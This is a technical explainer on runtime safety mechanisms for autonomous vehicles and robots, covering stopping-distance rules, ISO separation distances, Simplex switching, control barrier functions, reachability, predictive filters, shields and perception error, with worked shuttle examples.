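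That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that both vehicles brake equally hard, at 8 m/s². At 25 m/s with a 0.3 s reaction time, two such vehicles need only 7.5 m between them. With Intel's acceleration values and the same reaction time, RSS requires 53 m. Fast reactions make RSS much less conservative, but it still allows for a lead vehicle with better brakes, and that allowance accounts for most of the 53 m.

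### Keeping a robot arm away from people

Factories face a similar choice where people work beside robot arms. Under speed and separation monitoring, the arm must slow down early enough to be at rest before a person can reach it. The required distance is

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

- S_h is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops.
- S_r is how far the robot moves during its reaction time.
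- S_s is how far it moves while braking.
- C allows for a hand or arm reaching into the monitored zone before the sensor registers it.
- Z_d is the error in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the error in the robot's own position.

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) assumes a person walking at 1.6 m/s, a reaction time of 0.15 s, braking at 2.5 m/s², and a minimum distance of 0.25 m, which can stand for the last three terms of the protective separation distance, S_p. An arm moving towards the person at 1 m/s takes 0.4 s to brake. During the 0.55 s of reaction and braking, the person covers 0.88 m and the arm covers 0.35 m (0.15 m while reacting and 0.20 m while braking). Adding the minimum distance gives an S_p of 1.48 m. At a distance of 1 m, the arm may approach at no more than 0.56 m/s, and at 0.49 m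 it must be stationary.

A common installation approximates this with a laser scanner and two zones. In the robot cells described in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the arm runs at full speed while the outer zone is empty and stops when someone enters the inner zone. When someone is in the outer zone only, the arm's speed falls linearly as they get closer.

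The largest term in the example is the person's movement, which depends on an assumed walking speed and on every delay in the system. If a neural network that locates people takes 0.1 s longer than expected, the person and the arm together close another 0.26 m. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* therefore stresses that the calculation must use worst-case computing times. The person's assumed speed is more open to choice. For a small, slow arm, *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) allowed for hands moving at 0.8 m/s. With that study's other values and constant deceleration, the required distance is about 0.35 m, and doubling the hand speed would add 0.18 m.

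Caution slows the arm here too. In a 15,000-second simulation, Parma and colleagues' version of the standard method ran the arm at 15% of its planned speed on average and completed 41 laps of its path. A controller that could swerve around the person completed 994 laps, though it strayed from the planned path.

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification that many papers still cite for it. It is now in ISO 10218-2, which ISO (2025) revised to include most of the specification's requirements. Annex L covers the separation distance and is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must apply it. The standard covers industrial workplaces and excludes settings open to the public, so it would not apply to the shuttle or to a robot delivering parcels on a pavement.

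### Fences and limits on the machine itself

A geofence is a boundary on a map that the vehicle must not cross. To test whether a position lies inside, software can draw a line from it to a distant point and count how often the line crosses the fence; an odd number means inside. The check must also leave room to stop. If the shuttle needs 13 m to stop and its position may be wrong by 1 m, it must start its response 14 m before the fence. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air, so it has to turn away. At 20 m/s, with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², its turning radius is 20²/5 = 80 m, so it needs at least that much room when it approaches the fence head-on. The check depends on the position estimate, so if a satellite receiver drifts by 10 m, the enforced boundary shifts by 10 m without any alarm. A geofence also covers only location, which is one part of the operational design domain.

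Checking joint limits requires much less information about the outside world, because sensors in the robot measure each joint's angle and speed directly. Like a vehicle, a joint needs room to stop. A joint turning at 1 radian per second that can decelerate at 2 radians per second squared needs 0.25 radians, about 14 degrees, to stop, so braking only once it reaches its limit is too late. Checking whether a joint can stop in time requires correctly calibrated sensors and an accurate value for its braking ability, which falls when the arm carries a heavy load.

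Force limits apply when contact is allowed or cannot be ruled out. A robot without a force sensor can estimate contact force by subtracting the torque predicted for the motion from the torque measured at its motors. A difference of 50 newton-metres at a joint means a push of about 100 newtons if the contact is half a metre from the joint. The estimate depends on an accurate model of the arm and its load. If the arm picks up a part 2 kg heavier than modelled, the extra weight looks like a push of about 20 newtons. A force limit also doesn't account for what the robot is holding, and a hot metal bolt can injure someone at a force that would be harmless from a box of tissues.

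### Checking a planned path

Before a machine follows a path, a program can compute the machine's swept volume, which is all the space its body will pass through, and check whether any known obstacle lies inside. This volume can be wider than the machine. Suppose a shuttle is 2 m wide and its front is 3.5 m ahead of its rear axle. If the middle of the rear axle follows a circle of radius 6 m, the shuttle's inner side passes 5 m from the centre of the circle and its outer front corner passes √(7² + 3.5²) ≈ 7.8 m from it. The body sweeps a band 2.8 m wide, so a check that used a 2 m strip would miss a bollard just beyond the strip's outer edge.

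A collision check needs the planned path, the shape of the body and any load it carries, and a map of obstacles. Programs often test a series of positions along the path instead of the continuous motion. At 1 m/s with a test every 0.1 s, the positions are 10 cm apart, and the check can miss a thin rod between two of them. The program must therefore enlarge the body in its model or test positions that are closer together.

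The result of a geometric check holds if the machine follows its path closely and the obstacles stay where the map shows them. Gao and colleagues note that a geometrically suitable target can be out of date before the robot reaches it. A shorter look-ahead reduces this problem. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* describes a method that computes, for each moment of a movement, the space the arm could occupy if it had to stop then. This stopping volume covers a fraction of a second, so people have less time to walk into it, but the robot must recompute it continually.

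### Testing whether the measurements are possible

Most of these checks assume that an obstacle's reported position is correct. A plausibility check tests that position against the limits of motion. If the shuttle's perception system places a person 30 m ahead and, 0.1 s later, 10 m ahead, the person would have had to move at almost 200 m/s. At least one of the two reports is wrong, or they refer to different people.

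The general test checks whether an object has moved farther between frames than it could have. The limit is the object's top speed times the interval between frames, plus an allowance for measurement error. For a pedestrian who might run at 5 m/s, with frames 0.1 s apart and measurements accurate to 0.3 m, the limit is 0.5 m for movement plus 0.6 m for errors in the two measurements, or 1.1 m. The software must first subtract the shuttle's own movement, which is 1 m per frame at 10 m/s.

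The check uses two positions and the time between them, so its result depends on correctly matching both detections to the same object. In a crowd, the software may pair one person's first position with another person's second, which can look like an impossible jump or like normal movement. Limits loose enough for every runner and cyclist let smaller errors pass, while limits that fit only walking pedestrians may trigger an alarm when someone starts to run.

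A failed check indicates an error but does not identify which measurement to discard. The cautious choice is to plan for the nearer position until another frame shows which one is correct. Passing a check means only that the reports are consistent with one another. If the network places a parked van 5 m too far away in every frame, its reported position never jumps, and the stopping-distance check will pass at a speed too high for the shuttle to stop in time. The checks also cannot protect a person whom the network never detects, because there is no position to test.

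## How is an unsafe command replaced with a safe one?

When a stopping-distance check rejects a command, the shuttle is still moving, so a safety filter has to supply another one. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) brings the many designs for such filters into one framework.

We assume for now that the filter has exact measurements of the shuttle's speed and its distance to the obstacle. A filter that relies on a camera has only estimates of these values, so its guarantees are weaker.

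### Why checking the present state is too late

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) give the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car breaks no rule because it has not hit anything, but the crash is now unavoidable. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that currently breaks no rule, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the system can keep obeying the rules indefinitely.

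The shuttle must keep 2 m of clearance, and at 10 m/s it needs 10 m to brake. At that speed it is in the constraint set at any distance of 2 m or more, but in the safe set only at 12 m or more. At 10 m it has broken no rule, yet even with full braking it will come to rest touching the obstacle. (The 0.3 s reaction time would add 3 m to the safe distance. Leaving it out keeps the formulas short.)

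A safe set depends on both the machine and its controller. If the controller never braked harder than 2 m/s², the shuttle would need 25 m to stop, and the set would begin at 27 m. A safe set is defined by invariance, which means that a system that starts inside the set can always stay inside. Every state in the set has at least one command that leads to another state in the set, so a filter that keeps the system inside at each step doesn't need to check later steps in advance.

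The main controller is free to act only inside the invariant set, so the set needs to be large. Large invariant sets are harder to find than small ones. An easy example of a small set is standing still at least 2 m from an obstacle, but a shuttle confined to that set would never move.

### Switching to a backup controller

The simplest mechanism is a switch. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a main controller normally runs the machine, and a decision rule can switch control to a simpler backup. Engineers verify only the backup and the decision rule, so the main controller can be an unverified neural network. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) points out that the machine remains under proper control even if the main controller has bugs.

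Hobbs and colleagues give the decision rule as a short algorithm. Like the stopping-distance check, it predicts the effect of one command. If the main controller's command would lead to a state in the safe set, that command goes to the motors. Otherwise the backup controller's command goes instead. Suppose the shuttle is moving at 10 m/s and issues a command every 0.1 s. At 13 m from an obstacle, holding speed would bring it to 12 m, which is still safe, so the main controller's command is used. At 12 m, holding speed would bring it to 11 m, which is not safe, so the backup controller brakes fully and the shuttle stops with 2 m to spare.

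The proof is by induction. A command that passes the check leads to a safe state, and the backup controller keeps the system safe when it starts from any safe state, so the system never leaves the set of safe states. The proof does not depend on how the main controller works, so developers can retrain that controller without repeating the proof.

Returning control to the main controller is harder than taking it away. If the main controller regains control as soon as the danger condition clears, it may repeat the command that caused the switch, making the shuttle alternate between accelerating and braking hard. This chatter wears out actuators and jolts passengers. A latched system avoids it by keeping the backup controller in charge until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a person giving approval. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*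 (2025) uses a dwell time, a minimum period for the backup controller to stabilize the robot before the main controller takes over again.

Simplex can intervene too early if engineers underestimate the range of states from which the backup controller can recover. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this problem by analysing recovery separately for many small ranges of conditions before use. At run time, the software combines the results that fit the current conditions and can choose among several backup controllers. They tested the design on a path-following wheeled robot whose main controller had learned by imitating another controller. The robot stayed safe when they injected faults. The run-time decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst,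 less than a tenth of the control cycle.

Verifying the backup controller can also be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with a check during operation. The software passes the main controller's command only if the backup controller can supply a complete plan from the resulting state and the software confirms that the plan is safe. If a later check fails, the system follows the last confirmed plan. In one case study, the architecture provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally produced unsafe commands.

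Some designs hand over control gradually instead of switching. They average the two controllers' commands and give the backup controller more weight as danger approaches. Jäger and colleagues warn that the two commands can cancel each other out. If one controller steers left around a pillar and the other steers right, the averaged command steers straight at it.

### Changing the command as little as possible

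Control barrier functions give a gradual intervention without averaging. The method starts from a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter then limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so the system cannot cross. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, explain that earlier conditions did not let h fall anywhere. Under such a condition, the shuttle could never use up any of its margin, even with a kilometre of clear road.

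Many commands may satisfy the condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the request. With u for the command it sends and u_req for the one the planner requested, it solves

minimize (u − u_req)², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h) and the actuator limits.

For most vehicles and robots, dh/dt depends linearly on the command, so this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly and reliably. Ames and colleagues cite walking robots and scale-model cars that solved related programs 200 to 1,000 times a second.

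For the shuttle, h is the distance left over after full braking and the required clearance. With d for the distance to a stationary obstacle, v for speed and braking at 5 m/s²,

h = d − v²/10 − 2.

The distance shrinks at v metres per second, and the speed changes at the acceleration a, so

dh/dt = −v − va/5.

Let α(h) = h, so that h may shrink by no more than its own value per second. The condition becomes −v − va/5 ≥ −h, which rearranges to a ≤ 5(h/v − 1). At 10 m/s, this is

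a ≤ 5(h/10 − 1).

Suppose the planner asks to accelerate at 1 m/s². With a single command to adjust, the closest permitted value is the smaller of the request and the limit:

| Distance (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | Command sent (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| 22 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 8 | −1 | −1 |
| 12 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

At 30 m the shuttle could accelerate at up to 4 m/s², so the request passes unchanged. At 20 m it must brake at 1 m/s² or more, and at 12 m it must brake fully. While the limit applies, h shrinks exponentially, from 8 m to 2.9 m after one second and 1.1 m after two, and never reaches zero.

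The filter would start to slow a shuttle travelling at 10 m/s at 22 m, and the braking would build to about 3.7 m/s² and then ease. Under Simplex, the shuttle would hold its speed until 12 m and then brake at 5 m/s². The barrier filter is smoother but slows the shuttle earlier. Designers can adjust this trade-off through α. With α(h) = 2h, the filter would not slow the shuttle until 17 m. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, give industrial users a single parameter of this kind. In a study of assisted racing, Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, found that their filter intervened more smoothly than one that acted only at the last moment, and gave drivers a stronger sense of control.

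If h measured only the shuttle's clearance, h = d − 2, its rate of change would be −v. That expression doesn't include the acceleration, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. Hobbs and colleagues give the same example and point to extended barrier functions for such cases. Including the braking distance in h solves the problem here, but finding a suitable function for a more complicated machine is the hardest part of the method.

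### Computing the largest safe set

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a general method for finding such a function. It starts with a margin ℓ that is negative when the system is breaking a rule. For the shuttle, ℓ = d − 2. The value function V is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it responds as well as possible from now on. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) gives it in the form

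V(x) = max over commands of (min over time of ℓ).

No sequence of commands can keep the system safe from a state where V is below zero. All other states form the largest safe set that the model allows. The shuttle's best response is full braking, and its margin is smallest when it stops, so V = d − v²/10 − 2, which is the same function as h.

For most machines no such formula exists, and a computer has to calculate V on a grid of states. It first sets V equal to ℓ everywhere, then repeatedly replaces the value at each state with the smaller of the margin at that state and the best V that any command can reach in the next time step. Low values spread backwards from the rule-breaking states to those that lead to them. For a shuttle travelling at 10 m/s, 10 m from an obstacle, the value starts at 8, its present margin, and ends at −2. If other road users can move, the calculation assumes the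 worst move they could make at each step. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) identifies robust dynamic game theory as the basis of this approach.

The simplest filter built on V passes every command until the system reaches the boundary of the safe set, then applies the command that keeps V highest. Intervening this late makes the corrections abrupt. *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) combines reachability with control barrier functions by using a reachability value function as the barrier. The resulting filter keeps the large safe set that reachability provides, but limits commands gradually as the system approaches the boundary.

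The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, the shuttle's two variables give 10,000 grid points, and four variables would give 100 million. A car model that includes steering, sideways slip and wheel torque may have eight variables, which gives 10^16 points, or 40 petabytes at four bytes each. Engineers therefore do this calculation in advance, for small models.

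*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) trains neural networks on solved examples so that a robot can estimate V for surroundings it has just observed. V never exceeds the present margin ℓ, so the network learns only how much to subtract from ℓ. This amount cannot be negative, so no network error can place a detected obstacle inside the predicted safe set. But the network can still subtract too little to account for speed. For the shuttle at 10 m and 10 m/s, the correct amount is 10. If the network subtracted 7, V would be 1 and a doomed state would count as safe. Another method in the dissertation replaces the grid with a search over extreme commands and handles models with up to 13 variables. Like the networks, it produces candidate barrier functions without proving that they are valid.

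### Keeping a plan that ends in safety

A predictive safety filter does not need a large set of known safe states in advance. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), it enforces safety by planning a path over a limited time. In each cycle, the filter searches for a plan that starts as close as possible to the requested command, stays within every limit, and ends in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe, such as standing still. It sends the plan's first command and stores the rest. If the next search fails, the filter follows the stored plan, which still ends in a safe state. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) applies this method to racing, where the filter must avoid excessive caution.

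Suppose the shuttle is 12.5 m from an obstacle at 10 m/s. Holding its speed for another 0.1 s would leave 11.5 m, half a metre too little. Braking at 2.5 m/s² for 0.1 s and fully after that would be enough, so the filter sends a command to brake at 2.5 m/s². A Simplex switch would brake at 5 m/s² straight away.

For systems with complicated motion, the search can take too long. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three filters that use a fixed backup manoeuvre, such as braking or pulling into an empty lane:

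- Model predictive shielding simulates one cycle of the main controller followed by the backup manoeuvre. If that path is safe, the main controller keeps control for the cycle.
- Gatekeeper simulates many such paths, each with a different time for switching to the backup manoeuvre, and accepts the longest safe stretch under the main controller.
- A backup control barrier function uses the simulated manoeuvre to define the safe set, and then changes the command as little as possible to stay inside it.

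Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the main controller alone in every state where model predictive shielding does, and sometimes in others.

### Shields for discrete choices

Some systems choose from a short list of actions, such as "go", "wait" or "turn left", so their commands can't be adjusted slightly. For these systems, a shield determines which actions are allowed in each state. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys the technique. The engineer supplies a rule in temporal logic and a finite model of the system and its surroundings. Software then treats the system and its surroundings as opponents in a game. A state is safe if the system has an action that leads to another safe state whatever the surroundings do.

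To see how this works, divide the road into cells and let the shuttle move 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. Before each move, it may slow down by one cell per step, hold its speed or speed up by one. It crashes if it reaches the obstacle's cell. The software begins with all the states that are not crashes and removes those in which every action leads to a removed state or a crash:

1. At speed 2 with 1 cell left, even slowing to speed 1 causes a crash, so the software removes this state. It also removes speed 3 with 1 or 2 cells left.
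2. At speed 3 with 3 cells left, slowing leads to speed 2 with 1 cell left, which is no longer in the set. The software removes this state too.
3. No other state qualifies, so the calculation ends.

With 4 cells left at speed 2, the shuttle may slow down or hold its speed, but speeding up would lead to a removed state. A pre-shield gives the learned component only the permitted actions to choose from. A post-shield lets it choose any action and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Either shield can also operate while the component is still learning by trial and error, when it would otherwise have to cause accidents to learn which actions lead to them.

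If the model includes chance, perfect safety may be impossible. A probabilistic shield computes how likely each action is to satisfy the safety rule and blocks actions whose probability is below a threshold. Könighofer and colleagues used shields based on 43 rules for 31 Atari games, computing safety over a limited number of steps. They report that these shields produced the safest game-playing agents available at the time.

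Large models need long computing times and large tables of permitted actions. One version of the shield analyses only the next few decisions while the system is running, but its computing time has no upper limit, so it suits a robot that can wait for an answer but not a moving shuttle. For continuous motion, no algorithm can compute the most permissive shield in every case, so engineers must simplify the model or forbid some safe actions.

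### Guarantees, requirements and costs

All these mechanisms guarantee that a system that starts in the safe set will stay there, provided the model is right. They differ in which safe set they use and when they do the computing.

| Mechanism | What it guarantees | What it needs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The system stays where the backup controller can recover | A backup controller and its safe set, or run-time checks of its plans | Abrupt switches, and early ones if the set is too small |
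| Control barrier function | h stays at or above zero, with the smallest change to each command | A function h whose condition the actuators can always meet | Work to find h, and a small optimization in each cycle |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | The largest safe set the model allows | A model with few variables and limits on what others can do | Memory and computing time that grow exponentially with the number of variables |
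| Predictive safety filter | A plan to a safe state is always available | A model, a small safe set to end in, and a valid first plan | A search in each cycle, which may be slow for complicated motion |
| Shield | The rule always holds, or holds with a chosen probability | A finite model of the system and its surroundings | Long computation in advance, and large tables |

Jäger and colleagues favour Simplex for small on-board computers because its check needs little computation and its timing is predictable. Their argument is reasonable for machines with a good backup manoeuvre, though they are also promoting their own Simplex design. For the shuttle on a straight road, a barrier filter seems better because h is a one-line formula and passengers would notice the difference in braking.

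Engineers can also combine these mechanisms. A value function from reachability analysis can serve as a barrier, and a predictive filter's plan can end in any safe set. Hobbs and colleagues describe a general trade-off between computation done in advance and computation done on board, in which finding a larger safe set beforehand shortens the plan the machine must compute while moving.

### Safe systems that make no progress

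A system can satisfy all these guarantees by standing still. Suppose a delivery robot's goal is directly behind a pillar, and its planner commands 1 m/s straight ahead. When the robot gets close to the pillar, a barrier filter must remove the forward motion. Moving sideways would also be safe, but it differs more from the planner's command than stopping does, so the filter stops the robot. The robot then stays stuck because the planner keeps sending the same command and the filter keeps replacing it with a stop.

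*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, along with filtered systems that move away without limit or circle forever. Smaili and Berkane (2025), in *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering*, note that some of the resting points are stable. A robot nudged away from a stable one will drift back and get stuck again.

Backup manoeuvres can cause a similar problem. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with a refuge at the side. An obstacle as wide as the hallway swept through again and again at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The robot's backup manoeuvre was to return to the refuge. Over five trials with random starting conditions, the results were:

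| Filter | Share of time under the main controller | Reached the goal | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | no | 10.3 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 1.3 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 10.9 ms, or 1.3 ms with parallel computing |

With two of the filters, the robot went back to the refuge each time the obstacle approached. Those filters tested only whether it could retreat now or one cycle later, not whether it could reach the goal by continuing. With gatekeeper, the robot let the obstacle pass once, then completed the trip on a path that was safe with a later switch. In a second simulation of motorway driving, the same two filters caused needless lane changes, while gatekeeper never intervened.

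These results show that caution can come from the design of the test rather than from the danger. But gatekeeper looked up to 10 seconds ahead in the hallway, where the obstacle moved regularly. Nobody can predict a pedestrian's motion as accurately that far ahead, so gatekeeper's advantage would probably be smaller on a busy street.

Another remedy is to make progress part of the filter's conditions. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds guarantees that the system will stay near a reference path or converge to it, and demonstrates them on a driver-assistance task. This helps if a safe way forward exists. If a parked van blocks the shuttle's lane, the planner or a person has to find another route.

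### Commands beyond the actuators' limits

A filter's condition and the machine's physical limits can conflict, which leaves the optimization with no solution. Ames and colleagues use adaptive cruise control as an example. They began with the rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be at least 1.8 times the speed in metres per second. In a simulation, the resulting filter broke the limits for comfortable acceleration and braking.

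The same rule would fail for the shuttle. At 10 m/s, the rule requires a gap of 18 m. If the shuttle is 18 m from a stationary obstacle at that speed, the barrier condition requires braking at 10/1.8 = 5.6 m/s², but the brakes provide only 5 m/s². No command satisfies both the barrier condition and the brake limit, even though the shuttle needs only 10 m to stop.

Ames and colleagues solved this by building the braking limit into h, as the stopping-distance formula does. As long as h is not negative, the filter's limit of 5(h/v − 1) is never below −5, so the filter never calls for more braking than the shuttle has. But Ames and colleagues could derive such functions only for particular cases and left the general problem open. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides tests that engineers can run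 in advance to confirm that a permissible command exists throughout a region. These tests cover systems with linear equations of motion, which excludes many vehicles at the limit of their tyres' grip.

Safety rules can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence. A system with separate filters may avoid the ground first and cross the fence in the process. An integrated filter might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more to develop. Gao and colleagues conclude that every filter needs a fallback for when its optimization fails. For the shuttle, that could be full braking.

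### When the model is wrong

The shuttle's formula assumes braking at 5 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 2.5 m/s², a shuttle that made the Simplex switch at 12 m would hit the obstacle at about 6.3 m/s, even though the software had made no error according to its model.

Designers usually respond by planning for a range of conditions. Hobbs and colleagues add an unknown disturbance to the equations and require safety for every value within stated bounds. If the shuttle's braking could be as weak as 2.5 m/s², the function becomes h = d − v²/5 − 2, and at 10 m/s the safe set begins at 22 m. On a dry road, the shuttle keeps 10 m more distance than it needs.

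Some filters also return a system to the safe set after a small error pushes it out. Wabersich and colleagues prove this for bounded disturbances. Ames and colleagues show that the barrier condition has the same effect, because it requires h to rise whenever h is negative. This does not work for the shuttle, however. At h = −1 and 10 m/s, the condition would require braking at 5.5 m/s², more than the brakes can deliver. The shuttle's safe set is the largest possible, so it cannot recover from any state outside that set. A designer who wants room for recovery has to choose a smaller set and accept earlier interventions.

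A filter can also check whether the model still fits. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method that checks whether the surroundings behave as assumed in the safety proof and, if they do not, guides the learning system back towards states the model covers. For the shuttle, a test like ModelPlex's could compare actual with expected braking. However, the gentle braking that a barrier filter commands at 20 m would work normally even on the wet road, so it would not reveal that full braking had become weaker. Full braking at 12 m would reveal this too late, because the shuttle would need 20 m to stop. The filter therefore needs an estimate of the available grip before the emergency, for instance from the occasional test braking that Koopman and colleagues suggest.

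## What happens to the guarantees when a neural network does the seeing?

A safety filter's proof applies to the state that the sensors and software report, which may differ from the true state. If a neural network estimates the distance to an obstacle, the proof shows only that the shuttle will keep clear of where the network placed that obstacle.

At 10 m/s, the barrier filter limits the shuttle's acceleration to 5(h/10 − 1) m/s², where h is the distance in metres left after allowing for full braking and 2 m of clearance. If the network detects an obstacle at 20 m, h is 8 and the filter brakes at 1 m/s². But if the network can overestimate distances by up to 2 m, the obstacle may really be at 18 m, in which case h is 6 and the shuttle should brake at 2 m/s². If the network keeps overestimating by 2 m, the shuttle comes to rest touching the obstacle. With a constant overestimate of 3 m,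 it could hit the obstacle at up to 3.2 m/s.

A missed object is worse. Suppose the network misses a person at 20 m and reports a van at 60 m as the nearest object. Then h is 48 and the limit is 19 m/s², more than the shuttle can reach, so the filter passes any request to accelerate. If the network reports no object at all, the filter has no constraint to apply, though in both cases it works as its designers proved it would.

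These errors need different remedies. A safety margin can cover an error of 2 m, but a shuttle that allowed for an unseen person at every distance could not move.

### Adding a margin for measurement error

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, built the possible error into the filter's condition. An ordinary barrier filter lets h fall no faster than α(h). The measurement-robust version evaluates the same condition at the estimated state and demands extra room:

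dh/dt − (A + B|u|) ≥ −α(h).

Here u is the command. A and B are each the error bound multiplied by the maximum rate at which part of the condition can change with the state. A covers the parts that do not involve the command, and B covers the command's effect. Stronger commands need a larger margin because their effect may differ between the estimated and the true state. If the error bound is zero, the condition reduces to the ordinary one.

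Suppose the shuttle's speed is known exactly but its estimated distance to the obstacle may be wrong by up to 2 m. Only the α(h) = h term in the condition depends on distance, and it changes by one metre per metre, so A is 2 and B is 0. At 10 m/s and an estimated 20 m, the condition becomes −10 − 2a − 2 ≥ −8, or a ≤ −2. The filter therefore brakes at 2 m/s², as it should if the obstacle is actually 18 m away. If the estimate was right all along, the shuttle stops earlier than it needs to, 4 m from the obstacle instead of 2 m.

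Dean and colleagues prove that a system obeying this condition stays in its safe set, and they demonstrate the filter on a simulated Segway. The proof assumes that the error never exceeds its bound and that each sensor reading uniquely determines the true state. The second assumption fails for a street camera whenever a van hides a person, because the image would look the same if the person weren't there.

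Choosing the bound is also difficult because a vision network's errors usually vary with the situation. In *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise*, Walia, Black and colleagues (2025) point out that a single worst-case bound can make a system too cautious. Suppose the shuttle's network overestimates by up to 10% of the reported distance. A single bound that covers objects at 60 m must be 6 m, which would stop the shuttle at a reported 8 m from any object, while a bound that shrinks with distance would stop it at a reported 2.2 m. Walia and colleagues let the assumed noise grow in proportion to the measurement and require safety with a chosen probability instead of in every case. In two simple simulations, their filter was both safer and less cautious than one with fixed noise. Their error model leaves out changes in lighting and blocked views,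 which are among the most likely reasons for a street camera to fail.

### Steering when the obstacle's position is uncertain

On a straight road, the shuttle only has to decide how hard to brake. Steering around an obstacle is harder, because an error of a few centimetres can change which side it should pass on. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares two families of filter for this problem. Point-based filters, such as Dean and colleagues' design, evaluate the condition at the estimate and subtract a margin, but they tend to allow collisions as errors grow. Set-based filters look for one command that is safe for every state the robot might be in. If the obstacle could be slightly to the left or right, there may be no such steering command, and the robot hesitates in front of it.

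Rober and colleagues' drift-robust filter is a compromise that splits the barrier condition into drift, which does not depend on the command, and the command's effect. It uses the worst drift over all possible states but computes the command's effect from the estimated state, so it can commit to one side of an obstacle. This leaves a gap in the proof, because the estimate may give the wrong effect. If the robot estimates that the obstacle is slightly to the left when it is really on the right, steering right may cause a collision. After choosing a command, the filter can compute the largest such error and certify the command if enough room remains.

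The search for the worst case takes time, so Rober and colleagues also trained a neural network to supply the margin. They first trained it to imitate the drift-robust filter, then trained it further in simulation with penalties for collisions, unnecessary changes to the planner's commands and large margins. The neural version has no formal guarantee, because the network could supply too small a margin in an unfamiliar situation.

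They tested the filters on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, which had to fly past an obstacle while respecting limits on tilt and height. Each filter made 1,000 flights at each error level. At the lower of two reported levels, the standard filter failed in only 0.1% of flights. The results at the higher level were:

| Filter | Unsafe flights | Flights that ran out of time | Average time to goal | Computing time per step |
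|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier function | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| Fixed margin, small | 15.5% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.51 ms |
| Fixed margin, large | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
| Self-adjusting margin | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
| Set-based | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| Drift-robust | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| Neural | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

With no failures in 1,000 flights, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, so the difference from the standard filter is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison did not include Dean and colleagues' original filter. More importantly, the simulated errors always stayed within the bounds that the robust filters used. The results show that these filters work well when the bound is correct, but not what happens when it is wrong.

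Rober and colleagues also ran the neural filter on a four-legged robot that had to pass two obstacles. The robot estimated its position from its leg movements and underestimated the distance travelled by up to 18%. The researchers added a sideways error of 15 cm. With the neural filter, the robot completed all ten trials without a collision, compared with seven of ten with the standard filter. Ten trials is a small sample, and the robot did not have to find the obstacles because the researchers had calibrated their positions beforehand. The experiment therefore supports the method for errors in a robot's estimate of its own position more than for errors by a vision network.

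### Watching the assumptions behind the proof

Every margin depends on an assumption about perception, which engineers can write down as a perception contract. The shuttle's contract might require the network to detect every person within 30 m in daylight and to overestimate their distance by no more than 2 m. Engineers can then prove that the filter is safe if the contract holds, and separately gather evidence that it does. For a neural network this evidence is statistical, so a monitor has to look for signs that the contract does not hold.

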